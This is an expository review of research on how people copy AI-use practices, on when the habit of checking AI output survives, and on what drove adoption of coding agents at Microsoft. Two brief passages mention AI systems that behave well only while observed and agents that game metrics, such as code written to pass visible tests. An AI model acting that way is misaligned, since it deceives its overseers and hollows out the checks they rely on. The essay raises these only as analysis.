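Some advice stays useful when the AI model changes. Rogers expected tradition to be a poor guide to which foods to gather, since their availability can change quickly, and a better guide to hunting techniques, which are hard to work out alone and stay useful for a long time. "The assistant gets percentages wrong" is like advice about which foods to gather, because the next version may get them right. "Look up every citation before filing a court document" is more like a hunting technique. Its value depends mostly on how much damage a false citation can do, which changes little from one model to the next, so a newcomer can reasonably copy it from an older lawyer who has never used AI.

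Critical social learning helps less with checking than with most practices. An employee who copies a colleague's prompt can see whether the letter comes out well, but if she copies his habit of sending quotations unread, she gives up the checks that would show whether the habit is a good one. Copying whoever seems to get the most done doesn't help either, since people who skip checks save time.

Rogers also assumed that the value of a behaviour doesn't depend on how many others adopt it, and warned that this makes the model a poor guide to social behaviour. The assumption holds for a technique such as wording a request clearly, which works just as well if nobody else does it, but not when two colleagues each prepare half of a quotation, because one person's check is worth less if the other half goes out unchecked. Animals in the model also can't report their findings, whereas an employee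 who tests a new release can tell forty colleagues what she found and when. This can save them from testing it themselves and from guessing how old the advice is.

### When everyone follows the people in front

In Rogers' model, copying fails because the world changes, but a group can also settle on a bad practice even if the world stays the same. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this happens even when people reason correctly from what they know. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice is to follow the others regardless of her own evidence.

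In the simplest version, people decide one after another whether to adopt a practice. The practice is equally likely to be good or bad, and adopting a bad one is as serious a mistake as rejecting a good one. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which is right with probability p, and sees what earlier people did but not their evidence.

Suppose the staff of the office-equipment firm are deciding whether they can send the assistant's quotations without reading them, which is in fact unsafe. Each person tries the assistant privately and has a 70% chance of correctly judging that it is unsafe.

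1. The receptionist happens to see no errors, so she starts sending quotations unread.
2. The sales clerk sees what she does and also finds no errors, so he does the same. If he had found errors, his evidence would have cancelled hers, and he would have tossed a coin.
3. The bookkeeper finds errors, but two colleagues are sending quotations unread. If the practice were safe, the chance of both doing so would be 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595. If it were unsafe, the chance would be 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. Her own bad result has a probability of 0.3 if the practice is safe and 0.7 if it is not. Putting these together gives 0.1785 against 0.1365, so she concludes that the practice is safe with a probability of 57%, and stops checking.
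4. The warehouse manager sees three people sending quotations unread. He can work out that the bookkeeper would have done so whatever she had found, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him.

Nobody else learns about the errors that the bookkeeper found. Thirty people may now be following a practice because two people got lucky with it.

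Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate how often this happens. In the long run, the probability that the group settles on the right practice is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

When each person's own evidence is right 70% of the time, the group in a cascade is right about 75% of the time, hardly better than one person acting alone. If nine people instead shared what they had found and went with the majority, they would be right about 90% of the time. Cascades go wrong more often when the evidence is weaker, in about 37% of groups when each person's evidence is right 60% of the time. People who check only a few AI outputs and miss half the errors in them have similarly weak evidence.

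A practice that spreads this way is easy to overturn, because everyone knows that it rests on little information. One public test of the assistant or one expensive mistake could start the whole office checking again. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that behaviour may also shift if people merely suspect that circumstances have changed, so announcing a new model might have the same effect even if it was no different from the old one. A practice is harder to change when colleagues disapprove of anyone who departs from it, whatever the evidence shows.

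The model leaves out conversation and later feedback. The bookkeeper could mention the errors she found, and customers will eventually complain about some of the wrong prices. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that sending a wrong price and making an unnecessary check do equal harm. If a wrong price did so much more harm that people wanted to be more than 70% sure before they stopped checking, the receptionist's one good impression would not be enough, and she and everyone after her would keep checking. The model fits best where people can see each other's finished work but don't discuss how they produced it. Some of the workers Xia and colleagues interviewed described workplaces like that.

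### When people copy the best

Copying can raise a population's skill generation after generation if people copy the most skilled and some surpass the person they copied. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled this process in 2004. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) extended his model to generative AI in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. They distinguish people who use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but producing most of the work themselves, from people who use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the work.

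In Henrich's model, each learner tries to match the most skilled person available. Most fall short, by an amount that depends on α, the typical learning error. The results also vary by an amount β, so a few learners surpass the person they copied, and the next generation copies them. In a population of N people, average skill rises in each generation by roughly

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the error and the variation. In their main comparison, using AI as a complement cuts the error by 20% and the variation by 5%, while using it as a substitute cuts both by half. The table applies the formula to their starting values (α = 1, β = 0.5 and N = 1,000) for populations in which everyone uses AI in the same way. The skill units are arbitrary.

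| | No AI | Complement | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average learner's skill relative to the person copied** | −0.71 | −0.53 | −0.36 |
| **Rise in average skill per generation** | 2.74 | 2.76 | 1.37 |

The substitute user comes closest to the person she copies, so she does best when everyone learns from the same expert. But a population of substitute users improves only half as fast as one without AI. About 13% of learners surpass the expert in both populations, but substitute users surpass the expert by only half as much. In simulations that started with 10% of people using AI, the population with substitute users had the higher median skill at first, but the population with complement users overtook it after 18 generations.

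People in this model also copy each other's way of using AI, so it is closer to the subject of norms than the other models. Each person meets a random other and is more likely to copy them the more skilled they are. With the paper's settings, a person has a 73% chance of copying someone who is 0.1 units more skilled. People can see who is more skilled now, but not how much variation the population is losing. When everyone could meet everyone else, using AI as a substitute always took over.

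Complement users could prevail if people mostly copied members of their own group. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups, one with no AI users at the start, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. In one example, 85% of encounters were within the group, and use as a complement eventually spread to all three. The group that started with complement users had time to pull ahead, and people in the other groups then copied its more skilled members. In a wider set of runs with other values, this happened reliably only when more than about 90% of encounters were within the group.

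The evidence for the model is limited. Several experiments have found that people who write or brainstorm with AI produce more similar work, but these experiments measured single sessions rather than many rounds of learning. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have seldom tested Henrich's original model directly. They also assume a single AI system with fixed effects, and they leave out individual learning and the possibility that AI speeds up each round of learning so much that skills reach a very high level before progress slows.

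The model suggests that if every department in an office used the same prompts and checking routine, nobody would be trying alternatives that might turn out better. The groups in the model benefit from being partly closed to each other, which conflicts somewhat with the advantage of pooling evidence, but people can share evidence without sharing a routine. Sales and accounts could each keep their own way of checking the assistant and still send each other a list of every error they found.

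## When does the habit of checking AI survive?

People keep checking an AI system as long as checking is easy and they occasionally find a problem. But checking tends to remove the problems, because customers who check give the developer a reason to make the product safe. Once it is safe, anyone who still checks puts in effort and finds nothing.

One group of game theorists has modelled this question since 2021, treating trust as checking less. Their papers share several authors and methods, so agreement among their results is not independent confirmation.

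### From constant checking to spot checks

Han, Perret and Powers (2021), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, turned this kind of trust into a rule that a simulated player can follow. Two players meet repeatedly, and each can cooperate or cheat in every round. A shop's sales chatbot, for instance, cooperates by recommending what suits the customer and cheats by recommending something more expensive instead. Finding out what the other player did takes effort every time.

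The trusting player begins by checking every round and cooperates as long as the other player does. Once she has counted three more good rounds than bad ones, she checks each round with a probability *p* of 25% and cooperates without looking in the rest. If a check reveals cheating, she goes back to checking every round.

The average gap between her later checks is 1/*p*, or four rounds. A cheat who behaves well until she relaxes can therefore play about four bad rounds before she catches him. If she checked only 4% of rounds, he could play about 25.

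Han and colleagues let 100 such players copy whoever was doing better. Spot-checking was the most common strategy when each check took up to about 0.3 points off a player's score, where a round of mutual cooperation adds 1 point. When checks took off much more, players who always cheated took over. Unless checks took off nothing, a moderate rate of checking worked best, because frequent checks wasted effort and rare ones let exploiters succeed. Spot-checkers also did badly when the stakes were very high and the relationship lasted only about 20 rounds, because the losses from a few exploited rounds then outweighed the gains from all the good ones.

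In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) extended the model to other games and argued that counting checks can measure trust in both people and machines. They cited an experiment in which investors had to pay to see how their partners had behaved. The investors checked less when checking cost something, and less in later rounds, much as the trusting player does in the model.

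### A game between users and developers

Both players in those models have the same choices, but *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives users and AI developers different ones. A developer is either safe, which costs it extra, or unsafe. For example, the maker of the assistant at the office-equipment firm might test every update properly, or skip the tests and keep the money. Users follow one of five strategies, which have plainer names here than in the paper.

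- The **non-checker** uses the product in every round and never looks.
- The **non-user** leaves it alone.
- The **constant checker** tries the product, checks every round, and uses it again only if the last round was safe.
- The **spot-checker** starts in the same way, but after three safe rounds in a row she uses the product regardless and checks a quarter of the time. If she finds a problem, she returns to constant checking.
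- The **sceptic** also starts by checking every round. After three unsafe rounds in a row she gives up on the product and looks only a quarter of the time to see whether it has improved.

In the paper's simulations, a round with a safe product is worth 4 to the user, and a round with an unsafe one is worth −0.2 times as much, or −0.8. These units can be read as minutes saved or lost. Each relationship lasts ten rounds. The developer gains 4 for each round of use, gives up 0.5 per round to be safe, and incurs a penalty if people use its product while it is unsafe. The table shows average payoffs per round when the penalty is 0.1 and one check lowers the user's payoff by *m*.

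| User's strategy | User, safe product | User, unsafe product | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-checker** | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| **Non-user** | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Constant checker** | 4 − *m* | −0.08 − *m* | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| **Spot-checker** | 4 − 0.475*m* | −0.08 − *m* | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| **Sceptic** | 4 − *m* | −0.08 − 0.475*m* | 3.5 | 0.39 |

With a safe developer, the spot-checker checks three rounds and then a quarter of the remaining seven, for a total of 4.75 checks in ten rounds, or 0.475 per round. With an unsafe developer, anyone who checks has one bad round out of ten and then stops using the product, so their average loss from using it is only 0.08.

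Strategies spread by copying. A user who earns A compares herself with a random other user who earns B, and switches to that person's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(B − A))),

where β is how strongly people respond to the difference. Developers copy each other by the same rule. With β at 0.1, as in the simulations of finite populations, a non-user who meets a non-checker with a safe product switches 60% of the time. If a check costs 0.1, a spot-checker who meets the same person switches 50.1% of the time, barely more often than if she tossed a coin. Cheap checking therefore disappears slowly.

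### How success removes the reason to check

Whether spot-checking is worthwhile depends on how many developers are safe. Compared with a spot-checker, a non-checker saves 0.475*m* when the developer is safe and loses 0.72 − *m* when it is unsafe. They do equally well when the share of safe developers is

(0.72 − *m*) / (0.72 − 0.525*m*).

Bashir and colleagues don't report this break-even point. It and the figures below are calculated from their payoff table. If a check reduces the payoff by 0.1 (six seconds, if one unit is a minute), never checking beats spot-checking once about 93% of developers are safe. If it reduces the payoff by 0.5, the threshold falls to about 48%. If it reduces the payoff by 1, never checking always beats spot-checking. The sceptic still does better than the non-checker in that case, but only when fewer than about 20% of developers are safe, and below about 16%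 it is better not to use AI at all.

At the office-equipment firm, spot checks on the AI assistant are useful while its maker is careless. As the product improves, a colleague who never checks finishes earlier and gets no more complaints than anyone else. The others begin to copy him, even if nobody at the firm is lazy or gullible.

These break-even points depend on how much harm an unsafe product does. The harm is mild in the paper's settings, where an unsafe round takes away only a fifth of what a safe one brings. If an unsafe round took away 20 instead of 0.8, even a check that reduced the user's payoff by 1 would be worthwhile until about 97% of developers were safe. The habit of checking should therefore last longer for contracts than for lunch invitations. But when every developer is safe, spot-checking only lowers the user's payoff, however harmful an unsafe product would have been.

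### Where the population ends up

Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can last.

| Outcome | Condition for lasting |
|---|---|
| **Unsafe and unused** | Unsafe AI is worse for users than no AI |
| **Unsafe and widely used** | Unsafe AI is better than no AI, and the penalty is lower than the cost of safety |
| **Safe and widely used** | The penalty is higher than the cost of safety |

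Without anyone checking it, AI can stay unsafe and unused, unsafe and popular, or safe and popular. When it is unsafe and unused, a developer that started paying for safety would lose 0.5 per round because nobody would buy its product. A sloppy chatbot can stay unsafe and popular if it still saves people some time. If the penalty for being unsafe is 1, an unsafe developer with trusting customers earns 3 per round and a safe one earns 3.5, so developers stay safe even though no user checks. This penalty is an average across unsafe developers, so a fine of 5 that reaches one in ten of them counts as only 0.5, which just equals the cost of safety.

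When penalties are strong and the unsafe product is harmful, a population can settle either on safe AI that is widely used or on unsafe AI that nobody uses. According to the paper's conclusion, strategies that adjust their checking "do not change which long-run regimes are possible", but they affect which one the population reaches and how quickly.

In simulations of very large populations, when penalties were too weak to keep developers safe (0.1, against a safety cost of 0.5), the outcome depended on the cost of checking. At a low checking cost, sceptics became the most common users and developers soon all became safe. At a checking cost of 0.5, the population cycled. At a cost of 1, non-checkers took over, developers exploited them by becoming unsafe, and users then abandoned AI altogether.

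Bashir and colleagues link the cycles to a mixture of non-checkers and non-users. But by their own condition, that mixture exists only if the penalty is at least as high as the cost of safety, and in these runs it was lower. The payoff table may explain the cycles more simply. When most developers are safe, non-checkers do best and spread. Once few users check, being unsafe is more profitable, so developers switch to it. Checking then becomes worthwhile again, and as more users check, developers go back to being safe.

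The stability seen when checking takes little effort is probably a long pause in the same process. The paper's stability analysis implies that a population in which all users check and all developers are safe cannot last, because a user who stops checking does slightly better.

Chance and experimentation can make checking last longer. In simulations with 100 users and 100 developers, spot-checkers and sceptics were the most common users while a check cost no more than about 0.2. Bashir and colleagues also simulated users who learned from their own results instead of copying others, and who tried a random strategy 1% of the time. At a checking cost of 1, enough of these users spot-checked to keep developers safe. At a cost of 2, both checking and the use of AI died out, but when users and developers experimented ten times as often, 56% of developers stayed safe.

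### One person's check protects other people

So few checkers can keep developers behaving safely because an unsafe developer loses nearly all its income from each one. Suppose there are 100 users, all of whom use AI, and the penalty is the weak one of 0.1. If 12 users check, an unsafe developer earns an average of 0.88 × 3.9 + 0.12 × 0.39 = 3.48 per user per round, slightly less than the 3.5 that a safe developer earns. If only 11 check, it earns 3.51, slightly more than a safe developer. Twelve checkers are therefore enough to protect the other 88 users, who don't have to check.

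Each of the twelve spot-checkers would gain by stopping. If each check lowers her payoff by 0.1, a spot-checker who stops gains 0.0475 per round, or about three seconds if payoffs are measured in minutes. If developers respond by becoming unsafe, every non-checker's payoff drops from 4 to −0.8, but she bears only a small part of that total loss and can start checking again when it happens.

Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. People enjoy it whether or not they help to provide it, so they tend to provide too little. Copiers in Rogers' paradox benefit from other people's learning in a similar way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that markets will undersupply knowledge and tools for checking for the same reason. It calls for governments to fund certified datasets, registries of outcomes and open formats for audits.

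Companies can also check AI too much. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that put some of their effort into scoring well on whatever the firm measures instead of into useful work. Firms can pay for verification to discourage this, for example with hidden tests that catch code written only to pass the visible ones. If the firms face no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would leave society better off. With a common risk, verification also makes losses less likely. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification helps even where adding verification without cutting capacity would not.

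The disagreement is partly about who benefits from a check. An employee who corrects a quotation before sending it protects her own firm and its customer. She protects strangers only if her checking changes the developer's product or what other people know about that product.

### Leaving the checking to a regulator

In the model of Bashir and colleagues, safe AI lasts because unsafe developers are penalized automatically, but in practice somebody has to catch them. An earlier paper, *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), includes regulators as a third group of players, alongside users and developers. Its version of trust is simpler, because trusting an AI system just means adopting it, and users make that choice only once.

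Regulators receive funding whenever people use AI, and catching unsafe developers costs them money. In the basic version of the model, a regulator that does nothing gets the same funding without that expense, so diligent regulators die out. Punishing developers more harshly makes no difference, because no regulators remain to impose the punishment.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the government rewards regulators for each unsafe developer they catch, which produces some safe development and some trust if unsafe AI is not too harmful. But success undermines this remedy in the same way as it undermines users' checking. Let *x* be the share of users who adopt AI and *y* the share of developers who comply. A diligent regulator's advantage over an idle one is then

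−(cost of regulating) + *x*(1 − *y*)(reward − cost of punishing).

As *y* approaches 1, there is nobody left to catch, the second term vanishes, and only the cost remains.

The second remedy relies on what the paper calls discerning users, who adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. An idle regulator loses the funding it would get from these users, which adds *x* × (funding) to the diligent regulator's advantage, where *x* is the share of users who are discerning. This gain does not shrink as more developers comply. Suppose funding is worth 4 and regulating costs 1. If all developers comply, diligence is still worthwhile as long as more than a quarter of users are discerning and the rest do not adopt AI.

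Discerning users don't need to examine the AI system itself, but they need to know whether the regulator is doing its job. In the model, they learn this without effort. In practice, journalists, auditors or researchers would have to find it out and publish it, so part of the public-good problem moves from checking the product to checking the regulator.

### How far the assumptions hold

In these models, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which is why 12 checkers can protect 88 other people. If lawyers check and all use one product, while hobbyists don't check and use another, the hobbyists' developer faces no checkers and earns more by being unsafe. People who can't easily check may well end up using the same product. *Alignment Debt* (2025) reports a user survey in which 84.6% of respondents said they cross-checked AI output against other sources, but people with poor internet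 connections did so slightly less, probably because cross-checking needs a connection. The figure doesn't show how often or how well people check.

In another respect, the models are too pessimistic. A player who checks the AI can influence its developer only by no longer using the product herself. Real users of a popular chatbot share the same product, so one who finds a fault can publish it for the others to read. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge, among other limits, that their model assumes identical, evenly mixed populations and leaves out news about incidents.

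They also assume that a check always reveals the truth, as Han and colleagues did in 2021. Using the payoff table, if each check detects an unsafe product only half the time, a spot-checker keeps using it for about 2.4 rounds out of ten instead of one, and the number of checkers needed per 100 users rises only from 12 to 14. If a check detects it one time in ten, the number needed is 41. Checks that miss half the time do so well in this calculation because the unsafe product is bad in every round, so the user has several chances to notice. Users have far fewer chances to notice the errors of an assistant that gets 2% of quotations wrong.

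Checking is harder still if the output is written to convince. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that chatbots can very easily produce fluent, confident falsehoods, and that this may favour persuasion over verification, which takes effort. One open question they list is under what conditions mixed populations of people and machines become vigilant.

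In Bashir and colleagues' game, a developer also does not change from round to round. Three good rounds are therefore strong evidence about later rounds, but real AI companies change their products all the time. The game also leaves out the cheat who behaves well until the other player relaxes, who was the main threat to spot-checkers in the earlier games. Perret and colleagues compare this cheat to an AI system that behaves well under observation and pursues other goals once oversight ends.

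Most mistakes in an office are accidental. The assistant gets a discount wrong even though its maker tried to prevent that, and more checking won't deter such mistakes. Perret and colleagues included honest mistakes and found that spot-checkers could cope with them better than constant checkers. A constant checker retaliates against every slip, which can start a feud, whereas a spot-checker overlooks most of them. Overlooking slips helps partners keep cooperating, but a wrong price that nobody notices still goes to the customer.

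A check in these games also comes later. It shows the user what has already happened and helps them decide whether to continue, while the new employee compares a draft with the price list before sending it, so she can correct the mistake and keep using the assistant.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this kind of work. A worker can do a task herself or hand it to an AI that makes errors but doesn't try to deceive her, and she decides how hard to check. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. If she catches one, she redoes the task and may still get it wrong. Even though she is perfectly rational, a tiny change in her abilities can make her switch from doing everything herself to delegating everything.

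In their illustrative settings, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Putting these settings into their formulas shows what happens when a worker is so poor at spotting errors that checking isn't worth any effort to her. She does the task herself if it takes less than 1.4 units of effort, and otherwise hands it to the AI unchecked. At the switching point she is equally well off either way, but the value of her work to her employer falls from about 7.1 to 4.9 when she switches to the AI, because the employer loses more from a failed task than she does. Checking can therefore disappear even without a careless developer, because the person who would have to check doesn't bear most of the loss.

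Users can't put pressure on each other in any of the models. A non-checker earns a little more than her neighbours and they copy her, whereas in a real office they might tease her. If all developers are safe, her advantage over a spot-checker is 0.475*m*, where *m* is the payoff lost per check. When *m* is 0.1, disapproval would cancel this advantage if it lowered her payoff by just over 1% of what she gains from using the product. When *m* is 1, it would have to lower her payoff by about 12% of that gain. A social norm of the kind Bicchieri describes could therefore preserve checking when *m* is small, even where self-interest alone would not. But colleagues seldom see each other check, and as long as the product is safe, her results won't reveal that she doesn't check.

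## Whom do people copy when they take up AI tools?

Engineers at Microsoft were much more likely to try a new AI coding agent when many of the people around them already used it. Models of social learning would predict this, but it could also happen without any copying, because similar people often work together, managers can tell a whole team to use a tool, and teammates may need it for the same kind of work.

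### The rollout at Microsoft

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) draws on the usage records of tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026. An engineer using a command-line agent describes the change she wants in a window for typed commands, and the agent edits files and runs programs to make it. Microsoft offered its engineers two of these agents, Claude Code from Anthropic and Copilot CLI from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub.

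The researchers analysed who took up Copilot CLI. They left out anyone who had used it before 5 January, as well as engineers who had been given Claude Code, because they already had a similar tool. Everyone who remained could have started using Copilot CLI, so the records covered both those who tried it and those who didn't. Earlier research relied mostly on surveys and interviews, or on traces that AI tools leave in public code.

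For each engineer and week, the researchers measured how many of her colleagues had used the tool in the previous 14 days. They counted three groups separately:

- **Code reviewers** are engineers with whom she had exchanged at least three reviews of each other's code in the three months before the rollout.
- **Skip-level peers** are engineers who report to the same manager's manager, including those on her own team.
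- **Her direct manager** either used the tool or didn't.

They then estimated P, the probability that an engineer who had never used the tool would try it in a given week:

log[P / (1 − P)] = week + division + background + exposure.

Each term on the right is a number, or a sum of numbers, estimated from the data. The week term accounts for holidays and company-wide publicity, and the division term accounts for differences between large parts of the company. Background covers seniority, years at Microsoft, earlier coding activity and earlier use of Copilot in a code editor. Exposure includes all three groups of colleagues, so the estimate for each group holds exposure to the other two constant.

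The table shows the main results. Coding activity is the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) an engineer created per week before the rollout.

| Engineer's situation | Odds of first use | Odds of continued use |
|---|---|---|
| **Over a quarter of skip-level peers use it, compared with none** | 216% higher | 66% higher |
| **Manager uses it, compared with a manager who doesn't** | 82% higher | 22% higher |
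| **A quarter or more of code reviewers use it, compared with none** | 54% higher | Also higher |
| **Two or more pull requests a week, compared with none** | 34% higher | 31% higher |
| **Used Copilot in an editor on 60 or more days, compared with none** | 83% higher | 12–15% lower |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The paper does not report how many unexposed engineers tried the tool, but if an engineer with no exposure had a 10% chance of trying it, her odds would be 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Odds 216% higher would be 3.16 times as large, or about 0.35, which corresponds to a probability of 0.35/1.35, or about 26%.

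The estimates are for a single week, so the true starting figure may be much lower. If it were 2%, the same increase in odds would raise it to about 6%. If those rates held for 16 weeks, 28% of unexposed engineers would try the tool, compared with 63% of exposed ones.

Seniority and length of service made less difference. The two most junior grades had 13–14% lower odds of trying the tool than mid-level engineers, and people in their first year at Microsoft had 11% higher odds than those with 5 to 15 years there.

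### Trying a tool and keeping it

Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as continuing users if they used the tool on at least 5 of the 14 days beginning with their first use. They concluded that continued use was associated more with coding activity than with demographics such as seniority. In LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026), Daniel Russo, a software-engineering researcher at Aalborg University, drew a stronger contrast: "Trying is social; staying is about fit."

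The figures support only a weaker version of this. Colleagues' use still predicted continued use, and the 66% for skip-level peers is twice the 31% for the busiest coders. But skip-level peers' and managers' use was much less strongly associated with continued use than with first use, while code reviewers' use and coding activity were about as strongly associated with one as with the other.

The drop probably occurs because people learn different things from colleagues and from their own work. Colleagues can show an engineer that a tool exists and is worth trying. Once she has tried it, she can judge whether it helps her, and someone who writes code every day has more chances to do so. This resembles critical social learning. Code reviewers may influence both whether engineers try the tool and whether they keep using it, because reviewers continue to see each other's work. Engineers who had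 used Copilot in an editor were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest this may be because they had a familiar alternative to go back to.

The contrast may also come partly from who tries the tool. An engineer who tries it when none of her colleagues use it probably has a strong reason of her own, so she is likely to keep using it. Because the comparison group for continued use includes engineers like her, colleagues may look less important at that stage than they are. Two weeks is also a short time to form a habit.

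Other studies of how people learn to use AI at work find a similar mixture. *New employee Copilot usage* (Vorvoreanu, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found that Microsoft interns learned to use Copilot by trial and error, from colleagues' tips and from training documents. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of software developers in small and medium-sized Italian firms, found that social influence had little effect on whether they kept using generative AI. That result is based largely on developers' self-reports, and people don't always notice that they are following others. The interviews also suggested that developers influenced each other when they discussed which tasks the tools did well.

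### Copying or similarity?

Researchers call the tendency of similar people to associate with each other homophily. It can make a practice look contagious when it isn't.

A gap as large as the one at Microsoft can arise even if nobody copies anybody. Suppose that in half of a company's departments, the work suits a coding agent, and each engineer who hasn't tried it has a 6.1% chance of doing so in any week, compared with 2% in the other half. After five weeks, about 27% of engineers in the first half have tried the agent, compared with 10% in the second. If they all keep using it, an engineer in the first half who hasn't tried it now has many colleagues who use it, and her odds of trying it in the sixth week are about 216% higher than those of her counterpart in the second half.

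The statistical controls remove some differences of this kind. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers in the same broad division with similar coding activity and similar earlier use of Copilot. They could not control for enthusiasm about new tools or for the kind of project an engineer worked on, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate influence from homophily.

The strong association with skip-level peers, people who share a manager's manager, is a reason for caution. These peers may hardly know each other, while code reviewers read each other's work, so one might expect reviewers to matter more if engineers mainly copied what they saw. LeadDev suggests that engineers treat wide adoption as a sign of what the organisation values, but a shared project or a push from a senior manager would produce the same association.

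The groups may also differ in size. An engineer with four reviewers is in the top band when one of them uses the tool, whereas an engineer in a skip-level group of forty is there only when at least ten do. The 216% and the 54% may therefore describe quite different amounts of exposure. The records show only that colleagues used the tool, not whether the engineer saw them use it or heard about it.

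Shared tasks probably don't explain everything. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that in most occupations and tasks where anyone uses generative AI, fewer than half of workers do. People who do very similar work therefore often differ in whether they use AI. But an occupation is a broad category, and two software engineers may write very different code.

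Causation could also run the other way, because people who take up AI may start working with different colleagues. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* reports evidence of such changes from a field experiment. Reverse causation is unlikely to explain the result for code reviewers at Microsoft, since the researchers identified each engineer's reviewers using data from the months before the rollout.

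### Following the manager

An engineer whose manager uses a tool may take it up because he seems to know what he is doing, or because he has told her to. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that the association between managers' use and engineers' use could reflect explicit or implicit orders. Cat Hicks, a psychologist who studies software teams, told LeadDev that enthusiasm and fear of the boss look identical in adoption figures, at least in the short term.

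Employees do tend to use AI more when their leaders give clear direction. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analysed Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. Those who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, though frequent users may also be more likely to know what the strategy is. Employees who reported a clear strategy also tended to report more useful feedback and more trust in their leaders, so Makridis thinks they infer the strategy more from how managers behave day to day than from formal announcements.

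Managers can encourage use without ordering it. Teachers interviewed for *Relief or displacement?* (2025) became more willing to experiment with AI when their school district encouraged it or assured them that nobody would reprimand them for using it. Such permission makes AI less risky to try, but teachers still have to decide whether it is worth using. The interviewed teachers also said that other teachers made using AI seem normal.

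*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that some employees use AI even though their firm has not adopted it, so orders alone can't explain all use. Orders don't guarantee use either. In earlier research on software developers, reviewed in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), managers increased trust in AI tools by providing training and resources, but one study found that an organisation's encouragement had little effect.

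Managers themselves respond to what they hear about AI. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 American and British managers to watch one of three two-minute videos. One gave neutral facts about AI companies, one presented evidence that AI raises productivity, and one presented evidence that it displaces workers. The managers then said how likely they were to expand their team's use of AI and whether they would argue for more AI in their organisation.

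The video on displaced workers lowered both measures by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the average of those who saw the neutral video. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because more than 70% of the managers already had a positive view of AI. Among managers whose teams rarely used AI, it raised willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations.

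Managers were randomly assigned to videos, so homophily cannot explain the difference. But Merritt and colleagues measured what managers intended just after watching, and did not track their staff. The experiment shows that news about AI can change a manager's plans, but not whether employees would then follow the manager's example, obey an instruction or carry on as before.

According to GeekWire's *Microsoft’s new research finds an AI paradox holding companies back*, a Microsoft survey of 1,800 workers linked managers' visible use of AI to a 30-point rise in employees' trust in AI agents. This is self-reported trust, and an employee could report more of it and still check every output.

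### Experiments that vary what other people do

One way to rule out homophily is to change only what people believe about others. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) did this with parents of teenagers in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*. The parents said how much they would pay for an AI subscription for their own child if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their region used AI. The amount rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in teenagers' use, as Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* reports. At that rate, a parent would pay about $11 more at 80% than at 20%.

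The parents did not seem to take other people's use of AI as evidence that it was good. In follow-up experiments described in an earlier version of the study, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), information about how many teenagers used AI barely changed parents' beliefs about its quality. Information about possible harm lowered parents' opinion of AI and made them more likely to support banning it in schools, but they were still willing to pay as much for it.

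Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that parents feared their children would fall behind. A parent might prefer that no teenager used unrestricted AI, yet buy it because other parents do, much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma between two colleagues who can each skip a check. Employees competing for promotion may feel similar pressure, but a parent deciding about a child's education is in a different position from an engineer choosing a tool for her own work.

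At work, the equivalent experiment would give an AI tool to some people's colleagues at random and see who else took it up. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) came fairly close. It randomly gave some workers access to Microsoft's Copilot, then compared those who had many close colleagues with access to those who had few. But it did not randomly assign the share of colleagues with access, and it measured changes in meetings and shared documents, not the spread of the tool. Even in the high-access group, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, so the researchers warn that they may have missed effects on teams.

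Direct experience with AI can also lead to later use, without a colleague to copy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) randomly gave some scientists AI-generated feedback. Among those who had hardly used language models before, receiving the feedback had a small effect, raising later use by about 5% in relative terms within twelve months.

### Success, respect or numbers?

None of these studies can say with confidence whether people copied the successful, the respected or the majority.

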